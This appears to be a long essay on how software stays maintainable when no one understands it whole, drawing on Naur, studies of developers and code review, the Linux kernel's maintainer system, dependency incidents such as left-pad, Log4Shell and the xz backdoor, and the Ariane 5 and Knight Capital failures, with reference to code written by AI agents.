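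Naur believed that only people could have the theory of a program. He argued that nobody can write down criteria for recognising this kind of similarity, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. This argument is less convincing now that computers learn to recognise faces from examples, without written criteria. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics argues that code passes on part of the theory, in the form of traces. On this view, language models tend to extend programs in odd ways because they lack the theory, but they are extremely good at following the traces. If agents become good enough at this, a program could stay easy to change even when no person understands it. People would then depend on the agents to tell them what the program does and whether a change serves its purpose.

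### The life and death of a program

In Naur's terms, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. New programmers can learn the theory by working closely with those who have it, much as a student learns a musical instrument under a teacher. The program dies when the team breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people may notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

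To revive a program, a new team has to rebuild its theory. Naur thought this was "strictly impossible" from the documentation alone, and costly and frustrating even with some help. The new theory would probably differ from the old one and might not fit the code. He advised discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which would probably give a better result at no higher cost.

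The warning that the new theory may differ from the original is plausible. A new team at the pharmacy, for instance, could mistake the safeguard against stockpiling for a billing rule. But "strictly impossible" is hard to defend if it means that nobody can learn to maintain a program from what its authors left behind.

### What developers could not find out

Field studies of software teams give some idea of which knowledge was scarce before agents. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988), Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed staff from 17 large projects. One of the three main problems they identified was the "thin spread" of knowledge about the application domain, the part of the world the software was for. The others were changing or conflicting requirements and breakdowns in communication.

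The software engineer Ralph Johnson collected extracts from the study on a wiki page, *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*. Johnson describes the projects as mostly military, usually with hundreds of people working for about five years. On roughly a third of them, one senior designer had remarkable control over the project's direction and knew the domain better than the other developers. In one extract, someone recalls that it took "a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head". Designers also needed descriptions of how people would use the system in practice, but customers seldom passed these on.

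These findings are mainly about purpose. In the previous section's terms, most of the staff knew too little about the requirements (R) and domain assumptions (W), even though people were writing the code by hand. Writing code therefore never guaranteed that its author knew what it was for, though it probably forced more conversations with people who knew.

*Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) studied developers at Microsoft. The researchers sent two surveys to 1,000 people each, received answers from 104 and 176 developers, and interviewed eleven. Developers worked hard to build a mental picture of the code, and often kept it only in their memory. When they needed to know something, they explored the code first, then asked a teammate, and avoided design documents where they could. They averaged 8.4 unplanned face-to-face meetings with teammates a week.

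*Software Development at Microsoft Observed* (Venolia, DeLine and LaToza, 2005), a companion report on the same research, found that the problem developers most often agreed they had was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code (66%). Fewer than one in five people answered either survey, and the researchers did not check whether those who did were typical. These developers could read all the code they were asking about and work out how it worked by exploring it, but to learn the reasons behind it they often had to interrupt somebody.

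For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers for 90 minutes each and sorted the information the developers looked for into 21 types. Developers most often wanted to know what their colleagues were doing and what had changed in the code. The questions they most often had to put off included why someone had written code in a particular way, what a program was supposed to do, and what had caused its current state. Often the only person who knew the answer was unavailable.

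Developers had trouble working out both what a program is supposed to do, which concerns its specification or purpose, and how it got into its current state, which concerns its mechanism. So mechanism, like purpose, is not always easy to recover from the code.

### What code review did besides finding defects

Code review was one way people passed such knowledge to each other. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 reviewers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions.

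Finding defects was the most common motive, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those concerned simple logic errors, such as a case the author had forgotten. More than twice as many comments (165, or 29%) suggested improvements, such as making code easier to read or deleting unused parts. The second-largest category was reviewers' questions about the reasons for a change and the authors' answers.

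The 14% figure shows that people used reviews for much besides finding errors. It does not measure the share of reviews that found a defect, or the share of defects that reviewers caught. A single comment can prevent a serious failure, and the sample included only discussions with at least two comments.

Several reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part was understanding why someone had made the change. Among the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was mainly deeper and more detailed. They also rated finding defects as the aim of review that required the most understanding. A team therefore needed reviewers who already knew the code if its reviews were to find many defects.

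Reviews also helped produce such people. About 38% of the programmers put knowledge transfer among their top three reasons for reviewing. Some programmers added a whole team's mailing list to a review so everyone would hear about the change, and one manager used reviews to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Only 12 of the 570 comments were explicitly about passing on knowledge. But comments are a poor measure, because a reviewer can learn a lot from a change without writing anything.

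An AI reviewer can take over the search for defects and may well do it better than a busy colleague. But when the clinic's AI reviewer found that the code ignored failed messages, nobody at the clinic learned how the reminders worked. A company that judges AI review only by the errors it catches would not notice this loss of understanding.

### Changes that outrun the people

In *Software Aging* (1994), the software engineer David Parnas described two ways in which programs get worse with time. In "lack of movement", the owners leave a program alone while its users' needs and the world around it change. The pharmacy's rule aged this way when the packs grew from 30 tablets to 90. In "ignorant surgery", people change a program without knowing the idea behind its design, as later programmers did with Naur's compiler.

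Each such change adds an exception to the original design, and anyone who works on the program then has to know both the design and the exceptions. The people who made the changes never understood the program, and after enough changes the original designers no longer understand it either. The designers may have forgotten nothing, but they remember an earlier version. Parnas was more hopeful than Naur about written records. He recommended careful documentation and review, along with designs that keep each likely change within a small part of the program.

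Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360, proposed a limit on how fast a program can change. His law of conservation of familiarity, first published in 1980, holds that the average growth from one release to the next stays about the same over a program's life. In a later version, he explained that developers, users and even sales staff must master the system for it to develop satisfactorily, and that they lose that mastery if it grows too fast.

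The prediction of steady growth has not always held. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, had grown faster and faster for years. But much of the new code was in drivers, which control particular devices. People can write a driver without knowing most of the rest of the kernel, so this case is stronger evidence against the prediction than against Lehman's explanation.

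When people write all the code, they slow down once they no longer understand what they are changing, which partly enforces the limit. Agents can keep adding code after people have stopped understanding the program. Suppose a team understands all 100,000 lines of its program and can learn 1,000 new lines a week. The team keeps up if people add 1,000 lines a week. But if agents add 8,000 a week, after a year the program has 516,000 lines and the team understands 152,000 of them, or 29%.

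That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because nobody needs to know every line. *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* distinguishes black-box comprehension, knowing what a component does, from white-box comprehension, also knowing how it works inside. A team could follow a fast-growing program by knowing most of it only as black boxes. But the calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that the 152,000 lines stay as they were when people learned them, since agents rewrite old code too.

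If an organisation requires a person to understand every change before it is merged, Lehman's limit still applies to the program's growth. Review then becomes the bottleneck, as Anthropic says it has. Without that requirement, the program can grow as fast as agents can write it, and the limit applies only to how much of the program people can explain.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes harder. Storey (2026) adds two more kinds of debt in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, partly because she saw a student team get stuck when nobody could explain its design. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the absence or decay of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult.

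| Debt | Where it lives | How it might look at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Three separate copies of the 25-day calculation |
| Cognitive | People | Nobody can predict what larger packs will do to patients' stocks |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | No record mentions the limit of 100 surplus tablets |

Storey argues that the debts add to one another. If nobody wrote down what the refill rule is for, a new programmer can't form an accurate picture of it, so intent debt adds to cognitive debt. People who don't understand the system can't record the reasons behind it, which adds to the intent debt. They are also more likely to make poor changes to the code, as group B nearly did. Those changes make the code messier and harder to understand, so technical debt adds to cognitive debt.

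Agents may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests. Storey expects them to increase the other two debts, because people no longer have to work through a problem to get a program. A team could then have clean, well-tested code that nobody understands. Intent debt is especially hard to reduce after the fact. A programmer can clean up an untidy function years later, but may never recover a reason that its author did not record.

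This model is in some tension with Naur's theory. Storey writes in a follow-up blog post that the theory of a system is spread over people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. Naur held that only people have it, and group B lacked it despite having plenty of documents. The two views are easier to reconcile if they are about different kinds of knowledge. One sentence could have preserved the limit of 100 tablets, but the judgement that let group A spot a bad patch instantly is much harder to write down. Records of decisions are likely to help more with explaining a program's purpose than with passing on that judgement.

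Some practitioners doubt that the new terms are needed. Michael Würsch and others objected that cognitive debt is just the result of poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but replied that incentives have changed, and that when code takes so little effort to produce, even a disciplined team has to hold back deliberately to keep its understanding up to date. Others think a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know when it needs to, or that it can trust agents as managers have always trusted their staff.

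The debts are a proposed framework, and nobody has measured an amount or an interest rate for them, as one could for a financial debt. Storey instead offers warning signs, such as developers who are afraid to change the system, changes with unexpected results, and newcomers who take a long time to become useful. Each can have other causes. Newcomers may be slow because the work is difficult or because nobody has time to train them. It is also unclear when a team has to repay anything. A team that throws away a prototype after a month may never need the understanding it skipped.

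### Epistemological debt

*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) defines a related debt as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. It can grow in two ways at once. People who don't know the system accept generated changes without learning how they work, which Ginac calls non-construction. People who do know the system stop working out the changes themselves, so their knowledge gradually goes out of date, which Ginac calls divergence.

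Ginac illustrates divergence with an engineer who designed how a payment service retries failed payments. Over six months, agents rework that code, and she reviews and approves every change. Then some customers are charged twice. Because she remembers her design accurately, she goes straight to the check she built to recognise repeated payments by their keys, but it works as designed. The fault is in one of the changes, which gives every retry a new key, so the check treats each retry as a new payment.

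The example also casts doubt on review as a remedy. The programmers at Microsoft thought they learned from reviewing each other's code, but Ginac argues that reviewing a change is not the same as working it out. Both views can be right if reviewers learn something but too little to diagnose a fault later.

A team can have no epistemological debt and still have a lot of cognitive debt. If only one engineer understands the whole system, the epistemological debt is zero, because someone can explain everything. Storey would still say the team has heavy cognitive debt, because the understanding isn't shared and would be lost if that engineer left. Neither measure necessarily shows whether the program's purpose has been forgotten, because people can explain what a program does without knowing what it is for.

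Ginac and Storey disagree about whether rewriting code can restore understanding. Naur recommended that a new team start afresh, which an agent can now do with little effort. Ginac considers an agent's rewrite useless for this purpose because the team gets new code without doing the work that would have taught them how it operates. Storey suggests that teams could rebuild their understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a different design. That might work if people choose the tests and study the differences, but they seem unlikely to learn much from requesting a rewrite and glancing at the result.

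Ginac presents all this as an unvalidated framework, and cites experimental support for non-construction but no direct measurement of divergence. If the framework is right, organisations that rely more on AI should take longer than otherwise similar ones to find the cause of an unfamiliar failure, but no longer to notice it. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, which would require researchers to assess what maintainers understand before anything goes wrong, without letting them use AI.

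## How operating systems and dependency trees run without anyone understanding the whole

For about sixty years, it has been largely true that nobody understands a large program as a whole. People often cite this in response to worries about unread code. How reassuring it is depends on what people did know about those programs and whose job it was to know it.

### Minsky and Weizenbaum

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave an early description of programs that grow beyond their authors' understanding. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967), he was answering people who believed that a computer can do only what its programmer tells it to do.

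One of Minsky's examples was a program for a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In Warren Teitelman's first version, the cannibals ate the missionaries. Instead of rewriting the program, Teitelman typed in a piece of "advice" that made the part that measured progress reject the dangerous moves. He could do this without knowing much about how that part worked. But somebody might later add other advice that bypassed the progress measure in certain situations, and the cannibals would eat the missionaries again.

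Whoever noticed the fault could study the program until they understood it, or add more advice to cover the bad case. Adding advice is quicker, but Minsky warned that after enough half-understood patches the programmer can no longer predict what will happen and "begins to hope instead of know". He expected the problem to grow once several people could modify the same program from separate terminals, because none of them would understand all of it. The program could then no longer be said to follow any one programmer's instructions. People who correct a coding agent's work by typing further requests are in a similar position, except that Teitelman had written the basic program.

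Minsky conceded that such patches might make a program worse and leave nobody able to repair it, but he did not seem greatly alarmed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and author of the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he observed that by the time a gigantic system comes into use, most of its original programmers have left or moved on to other work. From then on, people make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and they cannot change those rules because any substantial modification is likely to stop the system from working.

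Operating systems were one of Weizenbaum's examples. Nobody liked the ones on certain large computers, and nobody could replace them, but Weizenbaum considered this merely inconvenient. He thought the danger lay in systems that helped governments make judgements, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. He wrote that "responsibility has altogether evaporated", because people can't argue with a result if nobody can state the rules behind it, and officials can act on it without feeling that they have decided anything.

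Weizenbaum developed the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where the chapter "Incomprehensible Programs" quotes Minsky's warning at length. One case in the book is the secret American bombing of Cambodia, during which the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of air strikes into false ones that senior officials then believed. The case only partly supports the argument, because somebody had to order the falsification and was still responsible for it, although the computers made it harder to see who. Benjamin Kuipers (1976), then at MIT's AI laboratory, drew the opposite conclusion from the book. He wrote that until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, "a human is responsible for any act of a machine".

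Weizenbaum did not expect anyone to understand everything. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted by his grandchild, the blogger Natalie, he pointed out that people constantly rely on "subroutines whose input-output behavior we believe we know". A shopkeeper can give change without knowing how mathematicians justify arithmetic. Weizenbaum also thought that even huge programs could be comprehensible if they rested on a robust theory. For example, users of a program for mathematics could check a doubtful answer against the mathematics.

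In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, Rosenberg argued that a system is incomprehensible only to particular people for particular purposes. An airline's booking system might be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. On this view, a large system can be in good order even if nobody understands the whole, as long as each person understands enough to make their own decisions.

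### How the Linux kernel divides the work

An operating system's kernel divides the computer's memory, processor and devices among programs. The Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers and on every Android phone. Its source code passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour, which is much too fast for careful reading, would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, to finish it. By then most of what they had read would be out of date, because developers make more than 10,000 changes for each version and release a new version every nine or ten weeks.

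People can work on the kernel without reading all of it because its developers divide it into modules. Code outside a module uses it only through its interface, which consists of the functions that outside code may call and an agreement about what each one does.

When the clinic's booking program saves an appointment, it calls a kernel function for writing to a file. A general layer finds the file system that the file belongs to. The file system, which is the code that organises a disk into files, picks the blocks of the disk that will hold the data. Another layer puts the blocks in a queue, and a driver turns each request into commands for that model of disk. The programmer who writes the driver has to know exactly what a request to write a block means, but doesn't need to know about files or appointments. In the letters used earlier, everything beneath a layer is part of its machine (M),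 and the layer's programmers need to know only how that machine behaves.

The interface between the Linux kernel and ordinary programs is very stable. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still leads it, treats any kernel change that breaks a working program as a fault in the kernel, even if the program relied on behavior that nobody had promised. Inside the kernel, developers change interfaces whenever they see a reason to. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, writes in the kernel's documentation that whoever changes an internal interface must also fix all the kernel code that uses it. A large project can therefore manage without stable interfaces between its parts, as long as someone updates the code that depends on them.

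The Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file records who looks after which code. It has more than 2,000 entries, each listing the files it covers, a status, and usually a person to write to. "Supported" means that somebody is paid to look after the code, "Odd Fixes" that the maintainer has little time for it, and "Orphan" that it has no maintainer. The last entry, "THE REST", lists Linus Torvalds with the status "Buried alive in reporters" and covers every file in the kernel.

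A developer sends a change to the maintainer of the part of the Linux kernel it affects. That maintainer passes on a batch of accepted changes to whoever looks after a larger area, and the batches eventually reach Linus Torvalds. Torvalds personally chose 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one 2011 release, according to the kernel's guide to its development process. For the others he relied on the maintainers, who relied on people below them. The guide calls this the "chain of trust".

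As a change moves up the chain of maintainers, an explanation of its purpose goes with the code. The kernel's instructions require contributors to describe the problem behind a change and convince the reviewer that it is worth fixing. Reviewers who add their names to a change certify that they consider it "a worthwhile modification to the kernel" and that they know of no problem that should keep it out. These judgments can be wrong, but reviewers have to make them before adding their names.

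A maintainer of ext4, a widely used file system, knows how it arranges data on a disk, why it arranges it that way, and what should survive a power cut. They may be unable to find a fault in a graphics driver, and they don't know what most of the world's ext4 files contain. But they can tell a bug from intended behaviour in their own part of the system, and they know whom to ask about the neighbouring parts.

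This arrangement is weakest at the interfaces, where two groups can each understand their own code and misunderstand each other. The database PostgreSQL uses a kernel function called fsync to make sure data has reached the disk. Its developers assumed that if a call to fsync failed, they could call it again, and the data would be safe if the second call succeeded. In 2018 they learned that Linux might report the failure once, give up on the data, and then report success. The mistake had been in PostgreSQL for about twenty years, probably unnoticed because it caused trouble only when a disk failed in a certain way. Nobody had the job of comparing what the kernel developers promised with what the PostgreSQL developers expected, which was how the mistake had to be found. PostgreSQL now shuts down at the first failure and recovers the data from its own log.

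Kernel developers also remove code that nobody will maintain. The maintainer of the code for Itanium, a family of Intel processors, stepped down in 2021, and the code's status changed to "Orphan". Developers deleted it in 2023, mainly because everyone who changed a shared interface still had to update Itanium code that hardly anyone could test.

### A pinball game that nobody could explain

In Microsoft's *Why was Pinball removed from Windows Vista?* (2012), the programmer Raymond Chen recalled moving several million lines of Windows code from 32-bit processors to 64-bit ones such as Itanium. Nobody at Microsoft understood the code of one program, Space Cadet Pinball, a game that had come with Windows since Windows 95. In the 64-bit version, the ball passed through solid objects. At the start of a game, it sank through the plunger that should have launched it and fell out of the bottom of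 the table.

Chen and a colleague tried to find out why. An outside company had written the code years earlier, with hardly any comments, and nobody at Microsoft had understood how it worked. They could not even find the collision detector, the part that decides when the ball has hit something. With millions of lines still to move, they could not spare days to study a game, so they dropped it.

The two programmers had almost none of what Naur meant by the theory of a program, but they knew what this program was for. They could see without a specification that the ball should bounce, and they could judge what Windows would lose without the game. In a payroll program, a wrong result from an unexplained rule might have looked like any other number, and nobody could have safely deleted the rule.

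Raymond Chen (2005) had managed to repair a different fault in the game, which was using all of the processor's time because it drew more than a million frames a second. The frame-rate display had room for only two digits, so the programmers had evidently assumed that no computer would reach 100. Chen limited the game to 120 frames a second, which cut its processor use to 1%. To make this repair, he needed to understand one small part of the program and what players would notice, but not how the ball moved.

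Chen followed up in Microsoft's *Filling in some gaps in the story of Space Cadet Pinball* (2022). No Itanium machines existed when the work began, so the team tested 64-bit Windows on another processor, the Alpha AXP, and the ball fell through the table there. Somebody later got the game working and put it back without telling Chen. Chen guesses that the fault was in how a shared library rounded numbers, or in the compiler, and that another team fixed it for other reasons. If so, the two programmers could have read every line of the game without finding anything wrong.

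The game's mechanism could still be recovered. In 2021 a hobbyist published source code reconstructed from the finished program, and others have since moved the game to many kinds of computer. Chen's team didn't have time to work out the mechanism. The story is therefore a fairly good argument for knowing what a program is for when nobody has time to understand it, but a poor argument that some programs are beyond human understanding.

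### Dependency trees

The whole kernel belongs to one project, with one person at the top. Most other software also relies on code from many separate projects. A dependency is code written by others that a program needs in order to run. Programmers usually get dependencies as packages from a public registry, such as npm for the language JavaScript. A package can have its own dependencies, so the whole collection forms a tree.

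Suppose the clinic's booking program uses ten packages, each of those needs three others, and each of those others needs three more. If no package appears twice, the program depends on 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 packages. Somebody at the clinic or its supplier chose the first ten, and the other 120 came with them automatically.

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) measured dependency trees in npm, using data up to 2018. It found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package named only about three dependencies directly, so nearly all of the 79 were indirect. A maintainer is anyone who can publish a new version, and many programs install new versions automatically.

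Black Duck, a company that audits software, reported in 2025 that the average commercial application it examined contained 911 open-source components, 64% of them included as dependencies of other components. The figure is not comparable with the one for npm, because an application is much bigger than a package. Black Duck also sells tools for managing the problem it describes. Even so, probably no one at the companies concerned could have listed all the components from memory.

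In September 2025, attackers tricked one npm maintainer into revealing login details and used them to add malicious code to 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other programmers noticed the code within hours.

Each package in a dependency tree may have a maintainer who understands it as well as any kernel maintainer understands a driver. But usually the maintainer doesn't know who uses the package or for what, and the licence disclaims any warranty. Nobody looks after the whole tree unless the organisation whose software depends on it does. Three incidents show what can go wrong, and different knowledge was missing in each.

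In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. They included left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Programmers around the world could no longer build their software, because popular tools depended on left-pad somewhere in their dependency trees. Another programmer published an identical replacement within minutes, but many dependency trees required an exact older version, so npm restored the original after about two hours. Anyone could have understood left-pad in a minute, but most of the people whose builds failed had not known they were using it.

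Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, had a dangerous flaw that became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell. If a recorded message included a certain kind of expression, Log4j would look up a value for it, and the lookup could fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker therefore only had to type such an expression into something that a program would record, such as the name field of a login page.

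Log4j's maintainers knew why the lookup feature existed. A user had asked for it in 2013, and one maintainer said after the vulnerability was discovered that they all disliked the feature but had kept it to avoid breaking existing programs. They had not seen how an attacker could use it. Most organisations that ran Log4j knew nothing of the feature, and many first had to find out whether they had the library. Engineers at Google found that in more than 80% of the affected Java packages, Log4j was more than one level down the dependency tree. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

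In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in the compression library xz. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz and had become a maintainer alongside Lasse Collin, who looked after it as an unpaid hobby. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached only early or test versions of a few Linux systems.

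OpenSSH, the login program, does not use xz. Some makers of Linux systems had modified it to report when it had started, and the library they used for this also loaded xz for an unrelated job. Each step was reasonable, and somebody had understood each one, but very few people knew that a compression library had become part of the login program. The incident also shows a weakness in relying on named maintainers, since the attacker was one. Freund had no responsibility for xz, but he knew how long a login should take and kept looking until he could explain the delay.

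### How few people know a typical project

Developers use the term truck factor for the number of people a truck would have to hit before a project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. They used each project's history to work out who had written enough of each file to know it well. Then they removed the leading authors one at a time until more than half of the files had nobody left who knew them. In 65% of the projects, they had to remove just one or two people.

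The researchers also asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. Most (84%) agreed that the people on the list were the main developers, but only about half agreed that the project would be in trouble without them. Some presumably thought that others could learn the code in time.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) reports that 16% of 1,932 popular projects had at some point lost all the developers they depended on. Of those, 41% survived because new developers took over, while the rest found nobody. Naur's view that nobody can revive a program from its code and documents alone therefore looks too strong, at least for programs with interested users.

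A small number of developers also write much of the most widely used software. *Census II*, which the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers published in 2022, found that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the code added to 50 leading packages.

All these figures use authorship as a measure of knowledge. This was always approximate because, as the field studies of Microsoft's developers found, authors forget what they wrote and other people read it. The method may fail altogether when agents write the code, because a project's history often lists the person who ran the agent as the author, whether or not that person read the result. If ten people each submit thousands of lines they have never looked at, the estimated truck factor could rise to ten even though nobody knows the code.

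### How far the precedent goes

Large software is good evidence that people can rely on code they do not understand themselves, but much weaker evidence that they can rely on code nobody understands. No one person can understand all 40 million lines of the Linux kernel, but nearly every line had an author who could once have explained it, and most have a maintainer who still could or who knows whom to ask. The parts that nobody understands are mainly those that the kernel's developers mark as orphaned and sometimes delete.

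Distributed knowledge worked when someone was responsible for each part and for its contract, meaning what the part guarantees to the code around it and what it requires in return. Most of the failures above involve a gap in this arrangement. The PostgreSQL and kernel developers understood the same contract differently, left-pad's users did not know they had a contract with anyone, and a maintainer of xz was lying.

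For operating systems and dependency trees to be a precedent for code written by agents, each part of that code would need a person who can say what it should do and what it relies on, knows why people want it, and has the authority to change or remove it. This person doesn't need to have read every line. The clinic's manager could take responsibility for the text reminders if they knew that everyone with an appointment tomorrow should get one, and that the program finds those people by looking for the status "confirmed". But at present the manager doesn't know about the status.

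A written contract would not be enough by itself, because the people responsible for something also handle cases that nobody foresaw. Rosenberg describes how the designers of a computer system for the Bank of America in the late 1960s found that no organised set of rules covered the bank's work. Staff had settled unusual cases individually, often informally. The new system needed explicit rules and left less room for such personal decisions. An agent that takes over part of a program from a person could cause a similar loss, even if it meets every term of the written contract.

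The boundaries between parts would also have to constrain changes. An agent asked to fix late reminders may edit the reminder job, the booking program and the message service in a single change. It can repair all the code that relied on the old behaviour, probably faster and more thoroughly than a kernel developer would. But in the kernel, the maintainers of the affected parts know what those parts are for, so they can also raise sensible objections to a change.

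The amount of code each person can maintain is a further limit. If the kernel's 40 million lines were spread evenly over 2,000 entries, each entry would cover 20,000 lines. If a project grew to eight times that size with the same people, each entry would cover 160,000. Some maintainers might cope by learning less about how their code works and concentrating on its contracts. Others would be responsible for their parts in name only, as overworked maintainers already are.

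Agents improve on the precedent by making it faster to find out how a piece of code works. Chen's team gave up on Pinball because two people could not spare a few days, but a present-day agent might well locate the collision detector in minutes. If people can get a reliable explanation of any mechanism when they need it, they have less reason to remember how it works. Somebody still has to notice that an explanation is needed, as Freund did with the slow logins, and be able to tell whether it is right.

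The kernel's developers have applied their own rules to coding agents. Only a person may add the line that signs off a change, and that person must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. This preserves the kernel's existing system of human review, but it limits the kernel's growth to what people can review. The high-volume accounts that Bodkin and colleagues studied are further from that system, so whoever runs them can't simply cite Linux as proof that their way of working is safe.

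## Failures caused by code whose purpose had been forgotten

Assigning an owner to each part of a program helps less if the owner no longer knows why the part is there or what it depends on. In three of the best-known software failures, code stayed in use after the reason for it, or the equipment that had made it safe, was gone. People wrote all of this code, and in the first case they had also analysed the faulty part closely.

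### A countdown feature that kept running in flight

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the error occurred in software that served no purpose after liftoff.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures how a rocket is moving and which way it is pointing. Before launch, an alignment function calculates which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless once the rocket moves.

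Ariane 5 used nearly the same system as Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the system switched to flight mode, which happened nine seconds before the scheduled start. The extra time was for the unlikely case that somebody halted the countdown in its last few seconds. If the ground equipment took back control while the function was still running, the launch team could restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes, long enough for a short launch window to close. They used this feature once, in 1989.

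Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", and the board presumed that they had not wanted to change software that worked well. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the rocket failed as follows:

1. The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became much larger than the engineers expected.
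2. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The program had no protection against an error at that point. The specification required the computer to report any such error and shut down.
4. The backup unit, which ran identical software, shut down first. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later.
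5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause the kind of error in step 2, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these would stay within limits, either for physical reasons or because the safety margin was large.

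That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against the new rocket's trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the system's specification. In the letters used earlier, W had changed and S had not. The engineers therefore mainly lacked knowledge about a domain assumption. They could still have found out the function's original purpose, since the board explained it within weeks, but the reviewers before launch had not considered what the function might do in flight.

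A careful reader of the code could have noticed that three conversions were unprotected while four nearby were protected, and asked why. The board found no justification referred to directly in the source code, and said the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The reader would also have needed to know Ariane 5's trajectory to see that the value would be too large, and Ariane 4's countdown to see that the calculation served no purpose.

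### A retired trading function

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A flag (a yes-or-no setting) could still switch it on.

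Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when it had traded all the shares in a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop once an order was filled, and nobody retested it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The programmers intended to replace Power Peg with new code and reuse the flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

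On 1 August the flag switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading went wrong, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so the same flag now switched it on there too.

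"Forgotten" only partly fits this case. The programmers knew Power Peg was obsolete, so they planned to delete it. They apparently did not know that it could no longer stop or that it was still on the eighth server. The people who removed the new code did not foresee what the flag would do without it.

The new code worked, so reading it would not have exposed the fault. Someone could have found that Power Peg would never stop by reading it and tracing what had happened to its counter, but few people would study code they were about to delete. Somebody had to look at the eighth server to find out that it still had the old version.

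### Software that had relied on hardware protection

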